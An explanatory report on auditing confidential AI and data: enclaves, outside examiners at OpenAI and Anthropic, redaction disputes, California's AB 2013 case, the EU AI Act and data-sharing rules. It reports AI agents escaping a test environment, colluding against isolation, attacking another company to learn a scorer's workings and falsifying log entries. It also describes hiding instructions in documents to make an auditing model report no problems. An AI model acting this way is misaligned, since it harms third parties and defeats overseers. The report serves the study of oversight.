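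A language model can handle questions that are hard to write as a formula, such as whether a licence's wording covers a new product. It could also search the bureaus' records for anything that looks odd, which might catch errors nobody had anticipated. But the auditor would then need a description of what the model found, and a free-text description could carry a borrower's details or a trade secret out of the enclave. The vendor and the bureaus would want to read it before the auditor did, which would give them a chance to suppress it.

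The model will also make mistakes. If it wrongly reports a forbidden use, the vendor can submit the missing evidence, perhaps an amended licence, and have the model repeat the check under the same instructions. A log of these appeals would show if a vendor kept changing its evidence until it got the answer it wanted. Missed violations are harder to deal with because the vendor has no reason to appeal against a favourable answer. The auditor could estimate how often the model misses violations by including some invented licences with known violations.

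A dishonest vendor might also hide instructions in its documents for the model to report no problems. If the model is open, both sides can inspect it, but the vendor can test the hidden instructions on its own copy. A private model chosen by the auditor would prevent this testing, but the vendor would then have to trust that the model's answer didn't secretly encode other information, although a single "yes" or "no" could reveal very little.

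Neither choice would help if the vendor left the incriminating licence out of the folder. The auditor would still need to check that the documents are complete, for example by visiting the vendor's offices or comparing the folder with the bureaus' own copies.

### What the parties have to trust

A zero-knowledge proof leaves the records with the vendor, and the auditor relies mainly on mathematics and correctly written software. An enclave also requires the parties to rely on hardware that holds the confidential material in readable form while it works. If the enclave fails, the records can leak, perhaps without anyone noticing, whereas a flaw in a proof system might let the vendor make a false claim without exposing any records.

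In return, an enclave is much faster. It can run the exact model the vendor uses for real decisions instead of a whole-number version, and it can keep the auditor's questions secret from the vendor.

Everyone has to trust that the chip maker built the chip as described and kept its signing keys safe. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company would need the manufacturer's help to break the seal. Trusting the manufacturer seems reasonable for a credit model, since Intel has little to gain from a bank's loan data. It would be riskier for a government checking a foreign rival's models on that rival's computers. Outsiders also can't rebuild the chip's lowest layers of software, because the manufacturer keeps the source code closed. Trask and colleagues reply that these layers are the same for every customer, so the cloud company can't alter them to target one victim. Gloria Z still thinks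 the biggest problem is that the hardware is hard to audit.

Companies also have to trust whoever reviewed the code. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, examined Google's Private AI Compute, a system that runs AI models on data from users' phones. Ten consultants spent 100 working days on the review, which did not cover the AMD-based platform underneath. An auditor of a credit model would be unlikely to have the resources for a review of that size. The auditor would do better to use standard enclave software that specialists have already reviewed, and read only the short test program.

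Physical security matters because the machine's operator has the best opportunity to tamper with it. Encryption hides the contents of memory, but an operator may still see which parts of it the program uses and when. The vendor should therefore not host a test of its own model. A data centre that neither side controls would be safer, especially if it records who opens the machine's cabinet.

Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in sealed hardware, including in recent designs. Attestation helps with known weaknesses because the signed report identifies the version of the chip's internal software, so the vendor and the auditor can refuse to send anything to a machine that lacks the latest fixes. They can also reduce the damage from an unknown weakness by using a fresh enclave for each test and putting in only the records the test needs, with names removed.

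Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several manufacturers. The auditor can then rely on whichever manufacturer it trusts most, and a false result on one machine would probably differ from the others. But every extra machine receives another copy of the model and the test, and a weakness in any machine could expose both. The method is therefore better suited to an open model and a public test than to the bureaus' records.

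A mix of cryptographic proofs and enclaves may work best for the bank's vendor. If the credit model consists of decision trees, the vendor can prove its training cryptographically without putting the bureaus' records in an enclave. The auditor can then use an enclave only for its secret loan applications, and check that the model it tests has the same weights as the one in the proof.

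## Letting outside examiners into the company

An enclave runs only the program that both sides have approved, so it can run only the tests somebody thought to include. Suppose one bureau's computers failed for a week, and the bureau wrongly recorded every payment due that week as missed. Nobody would have written a test for that week. An examiner working in the vendor's office with the records might notice the jump in missed payments, ask an engineer about it, and learn that the vendor had seen it too and trained the model anyway. Supporters of outside examination therefore want trusted people to work inside the company, under a promise of confidentiality, free to follow up whatever looks odd.

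Cotra (2026) works for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she argues that it is too early to speak of "verifying" or "auditing" the leading AI developers' safety, because their claims are too vague to confirm or refute and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. She wants investigators to work as scientists do, forming hypotheses about what could go wrong and finding many ways to test them.

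Auditing is more developed in credit scoring, where lenders have agreed on ways to measure how often a model misjudges borrowers. This gives an auditor something definite to check, but a routine check could still miss the week-long problem at the credit bureau.

### The Frontier AI Auditing proposal

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed regular audits of the leading AI developers. Auditors would check each company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. The audits would cover the whole company, since a model can do harm even if the company uses it only internally. Several of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that might carry out such audits, including AVERI and METR, so they have a stake in it.

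The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. The bank's vendor is not a leading AI developer, but the last column suggests what each level might involve if an auditor applied it there:

| Level | What the auditor does | Status | What it might mean for the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, and reports mainly on a particular system | The best of current practice; recommended for all leading developers | The auditor tests the credit model and reads documents that the vendor selects |
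| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers | The auditor chooses which files to read and which engineers to interview |
| AAL-3 | Takes less for granted and examines more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible | The auditor also checks independently that the files are genuine |
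| AAL-4 | Can rule out any deception serious enough to matter | Not yet feasible | The auditor can show that the vendor keeps no second set of records |

Auditors would get more access at higher levels. This could include the model's internals, the training process, computing power allocation, governance records and staff interviews. They would choose their own measures and could change the audit's scope when something unexpected came up. That would give them much of the freedom Cotra wants, despite her doubts about the word "audit".

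Brundage and colleagues also propose several ways to protect a company's secrets. The company could show its most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. If even that was too risky, an AI system could summarise or analyse the material for the auditors. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board, its executives and in some cases a regulator would get the full report. The company could correct factual errors before publication but not influence the conclusions.

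Companies already open confidential files to financial auditors, prospective buyers and the security specialists they hire to break into their systems. The vendor could likewise let two auditors read the bureaus' records in its office and take away only notes. Someone would have to check the notes for borrowers' details before the auditors left, but that is much less work than guarding a copy of the records.

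### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, several AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The attack harmed Hugging Face, but almost all the evidence about why it happened was on OpenAI's computers.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI let in three outsiders: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They originally planned to spend two days on site at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days.

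The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July.

Much of what a partner company would want to know was outside the investigation's scope. The investigators could not assess the extent of the security breach or OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and plans to prevent another incident. They also could not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, although the same kind of unauthorised communication had occurred during training since May.

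METR had recently described what an investigation of this kind needs, in a post summarised by The Decoder. The visit supplied some of it:

| What METR said an investigation needs | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour | No access to the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers |
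| Complete transcripts of the agents' work | About 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data for similar incidents | The origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |

The last row matters most for confidential training data. METR had suggested using an AI model to search the data and count how often similar incidents occurred. The search could run on the company's own computers, so the investigators would not need a copy of the data. The vendor could let its auditor search the bureaus' records in the same way, with limits on what the answers reveal.

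The investigators also received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, which OpenAI provided several times.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information before publication. It had agreed at the start that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, and the two sides negotiated how to describe the redactions. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some figures. METR wrote that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, nothing OpenAI removed was important to METR's conclusions.

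### What the visit established

Hugging Face could study the attack on its own systems, but it could not see how many agents were behind it or why they attacked. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were in contact, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many of them had been given tasks that a flaw in the test made impossible. These findings suggest a different remedy from the one a company would choose if it thought its models were just trying to steal data.

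The visit also showed how much can depend on which records a company selects. For the first two stays, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete. On the third stay, OpenAI used a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

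To check the larger collection, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. An auditor could check the vendor's files the same way, by picking 100 loan decisions at random from the bank's records and looking for each one in the vendor's logs. The sample must come from someone other than the vendor, or the vendor could leave the same cases out of both the sample and the logs.

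Roughly 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified. All the examples the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. Still, an overseer who received only the logs and could not question the staff who collected them would have found it harder to judge how far to trust the logs.

The three investigators could not read everything in six days, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. METR says it has probably missed other mistakes.

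Fortune (2026) reported that METR and Redwood's 91-page analysis came out on the same day as a 37-page report by OpenAI. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and checking it was not part of their job. Readers could compare the two accounts, but the outside report was not an endorsement of OpenAI's.

### Examiners with a desk at Anthropic

A short visit begins after something has gone wrong, whereas embedded evaluators work inside a company for longer, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk directly to staff. Anthropic announced the partnership in September, and in October it said it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access.

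Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the public cannot see everything the evaluators see. Some of the information could help malicious users, and some is commercially sensitive, including details about computing power and training. The public would have to rely on the evaluators' account of it.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Their combined time equaled about two and a half full-time jobs. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

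The examiners' access to a confidential document soon proved useful. In August, Anthropic had published a report on the risks of its models and kept a fuller version private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one important indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

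The public wording sounded more certain than the private wording, though it was not false. This mattered because Anthropic used a doubling as an early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, a view no outsider could have reached from the public report alone.

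Readers can do little to check METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

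### The dispute over publication

Anthropic and OpenAI publicly promised evaluators more freedom than they were offering in private, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But on 13 October, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

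The companies feared that evaluators working inside one laboratory would take its secrets to a rival. One source said the talks had covered two safeguards: letting the laboratory's employees observe the evaluators as they worked, and barring an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

Observers would make leaks less likely but would also discourage employees from speaking openly. An engineer who knew that the vendor had ignored a bad week of data might not say so in front of a manager. If the vendor insisted on observers, the auditor should still be able to hold some interviews without them.

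The companies' positions seem to have shifted during the talks. Stan (2026) writes in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, a summary of the Reuters report, that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. With new firms, it kept the right to review and approve reports while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removed secret details, and evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

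Anthropic's answer doesn't fit all of its earlier work with METR. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. METR published the review on 20 October, a week after the Reuters story, but had agreed to do it under these older terms, and Anthropic redacted nothing. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that under the newer terms Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions. METR therefore had more freedom to publish, yet its report under those terms lost most of its best evidence. This is probably because the older review drew only on Anthropic's internal risk report, while for the later assessment METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company and reviewed a much wider range of internal data.

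Another of Reuters' sources described the overlap that Bucknall and colleagues set out, in which the evaluator needs the information the company wants to hide. Courtesy or a longer contract won't remove that overlap, so someone has to decide in each case whether the evaluator's need or the company's secrecy matters more.

### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the examiner

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and Anthropic pays at least one of them. The consulting company Accenture will do embedded evaluation through Faculty, its specialist AI business. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

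In October, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive the loss of one client, but Faculty's managers may still care a great deal about keeping the contract. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with the companies that make the models.

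METR took no payment from either company, but it accepted free access to their models for its analysis, which it valued at about $400,000 for the six days at OpenAI. This access was of little use outside the investigation, so it was a weak inducement. It also made METR depend on OpenAI for how fast it could work. OpenAI raised the limit on METR's use of the models from 40 million tokens a minute during the first stay to 400 million by the last, which METR found very helpful. A less cooperative company could use such a limit to slow an investigation without refusing any request.

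An examiner can also feel pressure without any threat of dismissal. METR acknowledges that it worried about discouraging AI developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected how it drafted, edited and redacted its report. METR stands by its conclusions, but any examiner who needs another invitation has the same reason to soften a report, and most would not admit it.

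Personal ties raise further doubts. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that a lead investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work for METR. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the companies. People in the field say that the field has always been small and that former employees are well suited to the work.

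Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships and would impose waiting periods on people moving between AI companies and auditors. They would also standardise contracts so that a company couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor. Waiting periods would keep some experts out of auditing while experts are scarce. A compromise would let a former employee explain how a company's systems work but not help judge the company.

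In the bank's case, the bank and the two bureaus could choose the auditor together. The vendor could object only for a stated reason, such as the auditor's work for a competitor. All the vendor's customers could contribute to the fee. The vendor would need the regulator's consent to dismiss the auditor before the report was finished. A single customer might not have the bargaining power to get these terms, but a group of banks that rented the same model probably would.

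### One examiner for several rivals

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment that METR ran in early 2026, covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which compete directly with one another. METR also had staff at Anthropic when its investigators returned to OpenAI on 15 August. A rule against working at two laboratories at once would have made METR give up one of those two jobs if it applied to organisations, but METR could have done both with separate teams if it applied only to individuals.

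The narrower rule is better because an examiner who sees several companies can find faults they share. If two vendors had bought the bureau's faulty week of records, an auditor working for both could recognise the same unexplained jump in missed payments at each. Two separate auditors, bound to secrecy, might each dismiss the jump as a local problem.

Examiners may carry one company's know-how to another, as Charnock and colleagues warned. METR (2026) handles this risk by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to material that only certain staff may see. This limits how many people could leak a secret, but examiners who have seen it cannot be made to forget it. An auditor who has seen one vendor's method for predicting defaults will find it hard not to think of it when advising another. Examiners who serve rivals should therefore report faults and leave advice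 on fixing them to someone else.

Cotra sees publication as part of the answer. Competitors learn about one another's safety work mainly from what they publish, because social and legal obstacles make it hard to share detailed information privately. If examiners published their evidence along with their verdicts, every company could learn from it and outside scientists could tell which examiners were good. This works well for a description of an incident but would not work for the bureaus' records, which the auditor has no right to publish.

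### Who decides what to cut

Under their agreements, OpenAI and Anthropic each decided what to redact when they were examined. METR's right to disclose the redactions was a safeguard, since readers at least knew that something was missing and whether it mattered. But readers could not tell whether the redactions were necessary. Anthropic's explanation for its cuts may be right in every instance, or some cuts may have removed evidence that was merely awkward.

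A neutral reviewer could settle disputes over what the company may remove from an examiner's report. The examiner would write a full report, and the company would mark the passages it wanted to remove and give a reason for each. The reviewer, whom neither side could dismiss, would then read the whole report under a duty of secrecy and rule on each passage. The published version would include the number of requests the reviewer had refused.

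Neutral review of redactions has drawbacks. One more person would know the secrets, publication would take longer, and few people who have never worked for one of the companies know enough about AI to make these judgements. While examinations remain voluntary, a company that expected to lose such rulings might also show the examiner less. Neutral review may therefore leave readers better informed but examiners less informed than if the company had a right to redact.

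An official body could rule on disputed redactions if the law required companies to take part. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", with government-approved standards and the power to remove an auditor's accreditation. They modelled it on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. They want it to supervise auditors, but it could also settle these disputes.

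In the bank's case, the regulator could act as the neutral reviewer, because it already holds confidential files on lenders and does not compete with any of the parties. If the auditor found the bureau's bad week, the vendor might want to remove the whole finding, since naming the bureau would breach their contract. The regulator could let the vendor remove the name but keep a sentence saying that one supplier had wrongly recorded a week of payments as missed. The bank would then know to recheck the borrowers it had refused, while the other bureau would learn very little.

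### The deadline of 31 December 2026

In September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Anthropic describes the pledge as a commitment to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

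As of 5 December, the deadline had not passed. Anthropic had started early, naming METR, Accenture and the nonprofit SecureBio as evaluators by mid-October. OpenAI had brought in METR for a single incident and planned to let outside groups test models during training, but neither is the same as hiring an auditor for the whole company.

Meeting the deadline will also be easier than meeting the standard Brundage and colleagues have in mind. Anthropic wrote in September that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. A company could therefore meet the 31 December deadline with a contract that gives its auditor little access and lets the company veto the report. If the companies publish the terms of their contracts, readers will learn more from the terms than from the signing dates.

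## What the law makes companies disclose and what rivals may share

Most outside examinations of AI developers are voluntary, so supporters of a legal duty to disclose want the same minimum information from every company, including those that would refuse an examination. Opponents reply that public disclosure can destroy a trade secret, because published information can't be made secret again. A federal appeals court is now weighing both arguments in a case about a California law, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013).

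### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images or other content, if the public in California can use them. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their own websites. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists the twelve topics that the summary must cover:

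- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- how the data serves the system's purpose
- how many data points there are, which may be a range, and of what types
- whether the data includes copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, personal information, or aggregate consumer information
- how and why the developer cleaned or changed the data
- when the developer collected the data and first used it
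- whether the developer used synthetic data, which a computer generates

The law covers systems released since January 2022. It exempts some security, aviation and defence systems but has no exception for trade secrets. It sets no penalty of its own. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, the state would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

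The summaries posted so far reveal little. OpenAI's summary groups its data by broad source, such as public material, data from partners, and information from users. As Popular AI points out, an illustrator might learn from a summary which source to check, but not whether a developer trained on a particular drawing.

AB 2013 would not help the bank. The vendor's credit model scores applicants and generates no content, so the law doesn't cover it.

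### What xAI argues

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. The next day it posted a brief summary of its data that it said revealed no secrets. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped the state from enforcing the law against xAI until the court decided the case.

Its first claim rests on the Takings Clause of the US Constitution, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that a trade secret can be property. Under both California and federal law, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and if its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret.

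*Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (xAI, 2026) argues that the sources and sizes of xAI's datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets because they are valuable when kept secret and xAI takes steps to protect them. A rival that learned which sources it lacked could acquire them. For example, a developer of legal AI might gain an edge from an archive of court documents that its competitors had overlooked. xAI's staff sign confidentiality agreements, and the company limits each employee's access by role and by time.

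xAI says that AB 2013 takes these secrets in two ways. A "per se" taking is an outright appropriation, as when the state builds a road across someone's land. A regulatory taking is a rule that interferes with property so heavily that the state should pay for it. To decide whether there has been a regulatory taking, a court weighs the economic damage, the purpose of the rule, and whether the owner could reasonably have expected to keep the property.

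Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts the first theory will work, because a high-level summary need not contain the secret. A developer can state that it filters its data without revealing the filtering rule. The second theory is more orthodox. xAI began building models in 2023, before California passed the law, and it can't avoid the disclosure duty by withdrawing models it has released. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thinks this retroactive reach could strengthen xAI's claim. Hattingh answers that AI regulation was in its early stages when xAI invested, so the company had no good reason to expect that none would follow.

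xAI's second claim is that the law forces it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. The third is that the law is unconstitutionally vague, since it never defines "dataset" or specifies how detailed a summary must be.

### Why the judge refused an injunction

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), he accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret but found xAI's account of its secrets too general. xAI had acknowledged that many AI developers use overlapping datasets, and had not alleged that its own were unique or unusual in size, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. The company may have been reluctant to describe its secrets in a public filing, but courts can receive such details under seal.

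xAI came closer to succeeding on its speech claim. The judge thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between products. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and demands no more than necessary. He was unconvinced by xAI's suggestion that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing" on this claim, which is less than the likelihood of success that an injunction requires.

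On vagueness, he observed that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint.

The court denied xAI's motion for a preliminary injunction, but Loring (2026) stresses that it did not rule that the law was constitutional. A judge deciding such a motion predicts who will win before the parties have exchanged most of their evidence. xAI could still win by identifying a specific secret that the law would force it to publish, or by showing that the summaries are of little use to consumers. The judge also rejected the state's argument that xAI had no right to sue.

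### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), the company complained that the judge had relied on speculation that California might someday prove its case. California replied that the summaries are factual product information, and that xAI still hasn't identified a trade secret it would have to publish.

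Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit, and a coalition of scholars and civil society groups filed a brief supporting the state. They compare the summaries to ingredient labels. Courts have long allowed laws that make food companies disclose saturated fat, even though the companies would rather not. The groups ask for a more lenient test than the one Judge Bernal used. Under this test, known as *Zauderer* after a 1985 case, a state may require purely factual, uncontroversial statements if they reasonably serve a substantial interest and don't unduly burden the speaker.

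xAI relies partly on a 2024 decision in which the Ninth Circuit ruled against another California law, which made social media companies report how they moderate certain kinds of content. The nonprofit's brief replies that those reports would have revealed companies' opinions on heated political topics, whereas AB 2013 asks for facts about data. This seems right for most of the twelve topics, though "how the data serves the system's purpose" leaves more room for opinion than a count of data points does.

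Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also backs a relaxed legal test. In another brief, a group of AI researchers warned that undisclosed training data can hide "benchmark contamination", which means that the data includes test questions, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

The court heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. As of 28 November, the court had not published a decision. The proceedings before Judge Bernal are on hold, and developers must still post their summaries.

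If the Ninth Circuit upholds the refusal, xAI can still try to win the full case before Judge Bernal. If it reverses, California may have to stop enforcing the law against xAI but could still win the case. Either way, the Ninth Circuit's choice of speech test will guide lower courts on other disclosure laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could undo transparency rules well beyond training data.

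Both sides seem to exaggerate how much the summaries themselves matter. If the state accepts summaries as general as OpenAI's, publishing them will do xAI little harm, but an overseer won't learn much from them about errors in the data. More detailed summaries would be more useful but would also strengthen the trade-secret claim. Hattingh concedes that disclosure to a regulator might serve part of the public interest with less harm to the company. Another California law, SB 53, already lets AI developers black out trade secrets in the safety documents they publish.

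### Tiers of access in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives more detail to readers who are bound to protect it. Article 53 sets three tiers for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks:

- **The public** gets a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content. The European Commission's template asks developers to name large public datasets and the main websites they copied from, but asks for much less about licensed data.
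- **Companies that build on the model** get documents on what it can and can't do. These cover the types and origins of its training data and how the developer prepared it. The developer may still protect its trade secrets.
- **The EU's AI Office and national authorities** can request the technical file. This adds the number of data points, how the developer obtained and selected them, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and bias.

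Developers of new general-purpose models have had these duties since 2 August 2025, and the Act lets the Commission enforce them from 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Free, open-source models are exempt from the second and third tiers unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

If the vendor had built its credit model on a large developer's general-purpose model, it would belong to the second tier. The credit model itself falls under a different part of the Act, because the Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. If the bank and the vendor did business in the EU, the high-risk rules would give each party the following:

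| Who asks | About the vendor's credit model | About the bank's fraud model |
|---|---|---|
| The public | A short entry in an EU database on the data the system uses and how it works; a refused applicant can ask the bank to explain the model's role | Nothing |
| The bank | Instructions stating the model's accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, relevant information about the training data | Everything, because the bank owns it |
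| The financial regulator | The full technical file; the training, validation and test data, as far as its work requires; the source code, if other checks prove insufficient | Nothing |

The regulator could therefore inspect the bureaus' records at the vendor, and might find a week in which every payment was recorded as missed. The vendor's licences should permit such an inspection in advance. Article 78 of the Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets, ask only for strictly necessary data, secure it against cyberattacks and delete it once they no longer need it. Members of the public have no such duties, which is a good reason to disclose less to them.

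The last column has a gap, because the Act's rights of access don't cover the bank's fraud model. The Act excludes systems that detect financial fraud from the high-risk class. Yet that model's new scores made the credit model refuse sound borrowers. To investigate those scores, a regulator would have to use its ordinary powers over the bank.

Article 25 may help the vendor. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies an AI system, tool, service, component or process used in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The vendor could reasonably argue that the fraud score is such a component and ask the bank for notice before the scoring changes. It is less clear whether the bureaus must sign such an agreement, because the list doesn't mention datasets.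 Suppliers don't have to disclose trade secrets under these agreements.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them for systems like the credit model, to December 2027 at the latest. A bank should check which date applies before relying on these rights, and ask for the same information in its contract in the meantime.

### When sharing becomes collusion

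Several banks that rent the vendor's credit model might want to pool their results to see whether it misjudges borrowers at all of them. Competition law limits what they may tell one another, because competitors that know one another's plans can raise prices together without agreeing to. For example, a bank that knew its rivals were about to tighten their lending could raise its own interest rates with less fear of losing customers.

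In the EU, the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat exchanges about future prices or quantities as the most serious. An authority can find such an exchange unlawful without proving that prices rose. The risk is lower if the data is old, if it combines many companies' figures, or if it has little to do with how the companies compete. For this project, the exchanges might rank like this:

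| What the banks share | Risk |
|---|---|
| A technical description of a fault, such as a shift in the scale of a score | Low |
| The average error rate of many banks, some months old | Low to moderate |
| Each bank's current refusal rate, by name | High |
| Planned interest rates or cut-off scores | Very high |

An average hides each bank's figure only if enough banks contribute. If two banks of equal size learn that the model refused an average of 6% of their good borrowers, a bank whose own rate is 4% can work out that the other's is 8%. With five such banks, each bank can work out only the average of the other four.

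American antitrust agencies once considered an information exchange between competitors generally safe if a third party ran it, the data was more than three months old, at least five companies contributed to each figure, and no company supplied more than a quarter of any figure. The agencies wrote this "safety zone" for health care, but other industries used it too. They have since withdrawn it. In December 2024 they also withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they considered out of date, as the American Action Forum recounts. The Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance on Business* (2026) shows that they took comments on possible new guidance until 21 May 2026. The old thresholds are still a sensible starting point, but companies can no longer assume that an exchange is safe because it meets them.

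An independent intermediary can collect each bank's figures and return only the average. The EU guidelines recommend this kind of arrangement, with strict confidentiality rules for whoever manages the data. The arrangement reduces the risk only if the information returned is harmless. Agri Stats, which collects data from meat producers, was such an intermediary. The American Action Forum reports that Agri Stats settled a Justice Department case alleging that its reports had helped producers raise prices and cut output. In March 2026 the department also filed a statement in a private lawsuit by turkey buyers, who accuse producers of exchanging confidential prices through Agri Stats. The department took no position on who should win (Arnold & Porter, 2026).

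Delay is harder to reconcile with oversight. Error rates can wait three months, but by then a bad fraud score could have led to thousands of wrongful refusals. The banks could send fault notices immediately, leaving out prices, customers and plans, and save the averages for a quarterly report. Computer security offers a precedent. According to Pillsbury, the American agencies have suggested that sharing technical information about threats is unlikely to raise concerns. A notice from a bank to the vendor is safer still because they don't compete, though the vendor must take care not to pass one bank's plans on to another.

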